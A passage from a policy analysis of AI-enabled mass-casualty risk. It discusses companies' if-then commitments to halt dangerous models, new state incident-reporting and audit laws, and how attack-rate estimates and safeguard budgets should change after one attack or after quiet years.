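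Officials can also agree in advance to act if certain evidence appears. Carpenter and colleagues cite a proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a company would shut down a model that showed a specified dangerous ability. Most leading companies already have similar policies. Anterola and colleagues cite a review by METR of twelve published company policies, which found that nine included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting a model's release.

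Commitments to act once specified evidence appears require little before then, so people who disagree about the rate can support the same plan. It is hard to choose evidence that will come early enough. A trial showing that AI raised novices' laboratory success by ten percentage points could come before an attack, but a first epidemic would come too late to trigger measures meant to prevent it. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger has to come at least a year before the danger, and for models with published weights, it has to come before publication.

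Someone also has to be able to check whether the trigger has been reached. Anterola and colleagues point out that this is hard for outsiders because companies often rely on private tests. They add that a company with a stricter threshold may feel pressure to match a laxer competitor. They want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, which for biological weapons will require better data.

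### What the new state laws will reveal

Three American states will soon collect some of this evidence. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time as New York's and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

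The most useful reports may be about incidents in which few people or none were hurt. Such incidents should be more common than mass-casualty events, and companies have had good reasons not to disclose them. A series of reports about the same weakness in different models would show that a method of attack was available before anyone had used it to kill many people.

The reports will be much less useful for estimating how often AI enables mass-casualty attacks. They will miss attackers who use downloaded models, and many attacks may fall outside the laws, as a shooting planned with a chatbot would. A report filed within 72 hours, or even 15 days, will rarely establish whether AI made a difference.

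Even a complete record would narrow the range slowly. If the laws captured every AI-enabled event above the casualty threshold in the United States, and none occurred in 2027 or 2028, the upper bound on the rate would still be 1.5 a year.

The first counts will also be easy to misread. Reports will probably increase in 2027 because of new laws in New York and Illinois, whether or not incidents become more common. Several companies may report the same attacker, and one company may report the same incident to more than one state. Analysts would need to match these reports before estimating a rate.

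If auditors tested how often safeguards fail, as well as whether a company follows its own safety plan, their results could replace some of the guesses about what share of the risk a safeguard removes. In the epidemic example, that share mattered more than the rate. Auditors learn little about how many people want to attack by checking whether a company follows its plan.

### After one attack and after quiet years

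Mueller and Stewart write that "avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure", and that the public has often accepted a restrained response. But according to *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, officials seem overly afraid of what will happen to them if they fail to overreact.

The two-rate example shows how much a single attack should change a budget. Before any attack, the average rate is 0.11 a year, so halving the chance of a $10 billion event is worth $550 million a year. If one attack occurs in the first year, the estimated rate rises to 0.18, and the same protection is worth about $900 million a year. A legislature that then spent $5 billion a year on that protection would be overreacting, unless the attack had also shown that such events could be far more harmful than people thought.

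The choice of security measure matters as much as the amount spent. Mueller and Stewart judge that hardened cockpit doors were clearly worth their cost. They write that air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's entire counterterrorism effort and appeared to reduce the risk by a negligible amount. A similar contrast for AI might be between closing the loophole an attacker had used and imposing a broad restriction that would not have stopped him.

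Years without an event should lower the estimated rate, but by less if a safeguard has been working. With no safeguard, ten such years would reduce the estimate from 0.11 to 0.046 events a year. If a safeguard had halved the rate throughout, ten quiet years would be less surprising, and the estimated rate without the safeguard would fall only to 0.072. The safeguard is worth about $230 million a year if the rate without it is 0.046, and about $360 million if that rate is 0.072. If it cost $300 million a year, officials who forgot to allow for its effect would scrap it because they would estimate its value at less than its cost.
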